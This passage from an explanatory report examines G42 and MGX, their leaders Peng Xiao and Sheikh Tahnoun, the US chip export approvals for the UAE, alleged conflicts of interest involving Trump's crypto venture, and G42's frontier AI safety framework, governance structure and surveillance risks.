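| May 2025 | World Liberty announces MGX's use of USD1 | Commerce drops Biden-era chip caps; preliminary chip agreement |
| 19 November 2025 | | Approval for up to 35,000 chips |
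| 10 July 2026 | | Licence-free access to advanced chips |

### The charge of an exchange of favours

The Senate Banking Democrats listed ten decisions since 2025 that benefited the UAE and argued that these decisions raised the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026) reported the allegation in June. Besides the decisions affecting G42, the list includes an arms sale, MGX's stake in TikTok and the end of a US lawsuit against Binance.

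Their report relies mainly on press investigations and government announcements, and its details need checking. For example, it says Sheikh Tahnoun owns MGX, but Abu Dhabi set up the company and he chairs it. The report's dates are more reliable and show that several favourable decisions followed the investment. But it cites no message, witness or document showing that an official approved chips in return for money.

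World Liberty and the White House deny any conflict of interest, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). The Emirati case for the chips is based on investment. Xiao promised matching projects in the United States, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) records that the UAE reaffirmed its commitment to them.

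The approvals have other plausible explanations. G42 had begun meeting American demands under Biden, whose administration also made the UAE a major defence partner in September 2024. The chip caps that Commerce dropped in May 2025 applied to many countries. At Davos in January 2026, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued for partnership with the UAE. Supporters of this policy say that shutting the country out would push it towards Beijing, while controlled access would tie it to American technology.

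The war with Iran may also help explain the July 2026 rule. The Commerce Department justified the rule partly by the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began that February. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the chips as a reward for that help. The war can't explain the 2025 approvals, which came before it.

Commerce wrote in the rule that it intended to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, but did not explain why it singled out that company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story, pointed out that MGX had used the Trump family's stablecoin. MGX is also a major AI investor, so the preference may have had an ordinary commercial motive, but the lack of an explanation invites suspicion.

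The evidence therefore supports a conflict of interest much better than it supports a bargain. A conflict exists if officials' families can profit from people who need decisions from those officials, whatever the officials decide. Showing a bargain would require proof that the money influenced a decision, or that someone offered it to influence one.

### Scrutiny up to December 2026

Before the Journal revealed Sheikh Tahnoun's stake, House Democrats had accused Trump of profiting from foreign interests through cryptocurrency, in the Judiciary Committee Democrats' *New Report Exposes the Trump Family’s Multi-Billion-Dollar Crypto Empire* (2025) and the Oversight Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026). After the July 2026 rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its risks to national security.

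A shareholder in Circle, which issues a rival stablecoin, sued over more than $2 billion in UAE-linked deals, according to *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (Henderson, 2026). The plaintiff alleges that money tied to a senior Emirati official reached Trump through World Liberty, violating the Constitution's ban on presidents taking payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. World Liberty replied that it follows all US laws.

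In early November, Trump defended keeping his own stake in World Liberty, IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026) reported. Later that month, a Democratic lawmaker again questioned the timing of Aryam's purchase.

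## What the two men say about AI and its risks

Peng Xiao often speaks publicly about AI, mostly as an industry that can earn the UAE money abroad. Sheikh Tahnoun's views are harder to establish, because most of the evidence comes from official accounts of meetings he chaired and from articles by other people. No source cited here quotes either man on the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. But G42 has published rules for dangerous models, which offer a way to test its leaders' assurances.

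### Xiao on exporting intelligence

On a panel at the Dubai AI Festival on 26 October 2026, Xiao argued that the UAE could become an exporter of intelligence rather than energy (Abigael, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*, 2026). "Intelligence" here means the work that AI models do. Data centres in Abu Dhabi would run the models on local electricity, and customers abroad would pay to use them over the internet. The UAE would still depend on its energy, but would use it to make a more valuable export.

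Xiao based his case for exporting AI on the UAE's computing capacity and growing world demand, according to Aletihad's *الرئيس التنفيذي لمجموعة «G42»: الإمارات تتجه من تصدير الطاقة إلى تصدير الذكاء* (2026). He also said that the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people through the UAE's network connections. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), which took the figure from The National, noted that it came without an explanation of how it was calculated. The figure is a poor guide to demand, since most people who can connect to a data centre in Abu Dhabi can also connect to one elsewhere.

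G42 has a commercial interest in Xiao's ambition to replace energy exports with AI. It is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate, and expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026. EconoTimes noted that G42's announcement named no overseas customers and gave no forecast of export revenue. The government has no official target for replacing energy exports with AI.

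The plan also depends on the US government. The UAE has its own oil, but it buys its most advanced chips from American companies, and G42's licence-free access to them expires in April 2027.

### Xiao on open models

In July 2026 G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia had started. Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, quoted Xiao as saying that "frontier open models are essential". Frontier models are the most capable available. A model is open if anyone can download and run its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

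It is unclear from the quotation what open models are essential for. The usual argument is that they give a country like the UAE independence, because it can run them in its own data centres and adapt them to Arabic without a foreign developer being able to cut off access. G42 would also benefit commercially, because it rents out computing power and could offer customers an open model without buying access from the developer. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, since people need chips to run the models.

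The main objection to releasing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them afterward, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. G42's own rules reflect this concern, since the online summary of its safety framework mentions possible open-source release only for models at the lowest of four security levels, those with no significant security risks. G42 requires access controls from the second level up.

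Xiao's position is therefore consistent with his company's rules only if a frontier model has no seriously dangerous abilities, which is becoming harder to assume. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's finding that some of OpenAI's models, before safeguards, were "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats. A very similar ability, helping someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, is one of G42's own thresholds for extra protection. G42 could use open models that other companies release, but its framework would not prevent those releases.

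### Jobs, national control and regulation

Xiao's position on jobs does not appear in any source cited here. At the Dubai conference, the UAE's Minister of State for AI, not Xiao, warned of disruption to the public and private sectors.

At the end of 2025, Xiao emphasised national control of computing, or "sovereign" computing, which G42 also sells to governments. This control is limited, because Stargate UAE will have American operators and the US government sets conditions on G42's chips.

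Xiao's clearest statement on regulation is his foreword to G42's October 2025 transparency report. He called strong governance "a prerequisite" for AI and wrote that the company welcomed scrutiny, but he did not call for new binding laws. In the report, G42 mostly describes its own governance, which is built on voluntary commitments and international standards, though it also accepts that oversight lies with the UAE's AI ministry.

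### What is known of Sheikh Tahnoun's views

The best evidence of Sheikh Tahnoun's views comes from the decisions of the bodies he chairs. At the end of 2025, the G42 board committed to sovereign computing and national security requirements. This suggests that he sees AI as part of the state's power, though the official account does not separate his opinions from those of the other directors. His interests as an official and as chairman align, because G42 and MGX both gain when Abu Dhabi spends more on AI.

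Sheikh Tahnoun's enthusiasm for his chess computer, Hydra, suggests a personal interest in AI, but it doesn't show how he would handle a dangerous model.

The Guardian investigated Sheikh Tahnoun's career, and Arabic media covered the investigation at the start of October 2026. According to Arabi21's *«رجل الظل» الإماراتي* (2026), the newspaper described how he combined security, money and technology, and built a network of influence with $1.5 trillion in assets that extended into AI. That figure matches the older estimate, which included ADQ.

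A day later, Middle East Monitor published *UAE spymaster who wants to 'eliminate all threats' seeks an iron grip* (2026). The headline quotes the phrase "eliminate all threats" without identifying the speaker, the occasion or the threats. The words could be Sheikh Tahnoun's own or someone else's description of him, and they could refer to terrorism or political opponents rather than AI. Without an original source, the phrase is not evidence of what he thinks about AI.

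### Loss of control and catastrophic misuse

In his foreword, Xiao promises safety, fairness, accountability and inclusion in general terms. He does not mention loss of control, weapons or surveillance. The company's policy is more specific than the foreword.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, G42 and other companies promised to publish safety rules for their most advanced models. G42 (2025) released its Frontier AI Safety Framework the following February, after working on it with METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had made the same promise but had published nothing when SaferAI assessed the companies' frameworks.

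Under the framework, G42 tests whether its models can help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Each capability threshold requires deployment measures, which stop users from getting dangerous help from a model, and security measures, which stop thieves from taking its weights. Each type of measure has four levels. At the top deployment level, a model should resist even state-supported attempts to bypass its safeguards.

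According to METR, the framework requires G42 to restrict a model's deployment if the company can't reach the required deployment level, and to pause further development of the model's capabilities if it can't reach the required security level.

G42's framework gives loss of control much less weight than biological and cyber threats. When G42 announced the framework, it said the thresholds covered "autonomous decision-making risks" as well as those two threats, according to Aletihad, and it repeated this in the 2025 transparency report. But the framework's initial list contains only the biological and cyber threats, and G42's summary lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as "potential future additions". The company therefore advertised a protection that its framework had not yet fully defined.

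SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies against standards adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. G42 came third with 24 per cent, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The median was 18 per cent, so a company could rank third and still have large gaps.

| Area | G42 | Median of 12 companies | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 16% | 32% |
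| Analysing and evaluating risks | 18% | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 24% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 38% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 24% | 18% | 34% |

G42's best score was for its written goals for protecting model weights, where its 90 per cent was the highest of any company. Preventing theft was a natural priority for a company trying to convince Washington that its technology was safe from China. But G42 was among the eight companies that scored 25 per cent or less on clear commitments to halt development.

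SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. It also scored only companies' written commitments, so a company that ignored a detailed framework could still outscore one that behaved well but published little.

### Who can stop a model

The framework created a Frontier AI Governance Board of four officers. According to Aletihad, they were Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, who led the board; Alexander Trafton, head of technology risk; Adele O'Herlihy, head of responsible AI; and Martin Edelman, the general counsel. The board reviews safety protocols and risk assessments, investigates breaches, and takes serious ones to G42's Executive Leadership Committee.

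Neither Xiao nor Sheikh Tahnoun was among the four. But Edelman also sits on G42's board of directors under Sheikh Tahnoun, and reportedly joined World Liberty's board with Xiao. His seat on G42's board gives the safety officers direct access to the directors but makes the officers somewhat less independent.

The halting rule that METR quotes requires a restriction or a pause but does not specify who must order it. By contrast, OpenAI gives the final decision to its chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses, and the South Korean company Naver gives it to its board or the board's risk committee.

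G42 filled in much of the structure in its transparency report eight months later. By then it described a Frontier AI Governance and Sensitive Use Case Committee with nearly the same duties as the original governance board, so the committee was probably the same body under a new name.

| Who | Power over AI projects | Link to the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI team | Signs off projects | Reports to senior leaders and the Executive Council |
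| Review committee | Can halt a project in extreme cases | Reports its evaluations to the responsible AI team |
| Frontier and sensitive-use committee | Approves or refuses high-risk uses | Sends its assessments to the responsible AI team |
| Responsible AI Executive Council | Approves policy and oversees the whole system | Gets its authority from the chief executive; reports to the board |
| Board of directors | Receives the council's reports and recommendations | Chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun |

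On paper, a project does not launch if either committee finds the risk too high and the developers can't reduce it. Employees and outsiders can also report concerns through an anonymous hotline run by another company.

The top of the structure is less independent. Because the Executive Council gets its authority from Xiao, he could presumably change its membership or powers. G42 does not explain in the report what would happen if he wanted to launch a model that a committee had refused. Business leaders can also use the company's general risk process to ask for advance permission to depart from the responsible AI policy. The board hears from the council but has no vote on individual models.

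Some of these arrangements were still new or unfinished in October 2025. G42 wrote that the Executive Council was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that the council's work had barely begun, and described the annual external audits in the future tense. Xiao's promise of openness will be easier to believe when G42 publishes an audit or an example of a project it stopped.

### Surveillance by the state

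The framework's deployment rules are meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from "bad actors", and it mentions states as possible sponsors of an attack on G42's models. The biological and cyber thresholds would not cover an authorised government customer who uses a model to watch critics.

G42's broader responsible AI policy does apply to such customers. The company treats AI in law enforcement and migration as high risk, sends sensitive uses to a special committee, and lists privacy and explicit consent among its principles. It has also introduced "flow-down requirements", which can limit what customers do with a model after they receive it. These partly address a problem Xiao acknowledged in 2023, that G42 lost control of data and models once customers had them. But G42 would still have to enforce the limits, sometimes against the government it depends on for business.

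Sheikh Tahnoun is both G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser. This is a particular concern because the UAE has a record of targeting activists, including the 2012 spyware attack linked to his offices. A security service that wants a new surveillance tool usually has to persuade a supplier to sell it, and the supplier can refuse. At G42, the officers who review sensitive uses might have to oppose their own chairman to refuse a request.

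AI also makes surveillance cheaper, because agencies once needed many analysts to read messages and compare records, and a model can search far more material with far fewer people. In April 2026 the UAE announced a plan to use AI agents in half of its government sectors, services and operations within two years, according to EconoTimes. The stated aims are lower costs and higher productivity, and most of the uses may be harmless. But the plan could give AI systems access to many more personal records, and G42 already sells data analysis to the state.

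American oversight helps only partly, because Washington's conditions are mainly about China. A system can meet them while the Emirati authorities use it to monitor people in the UAE.
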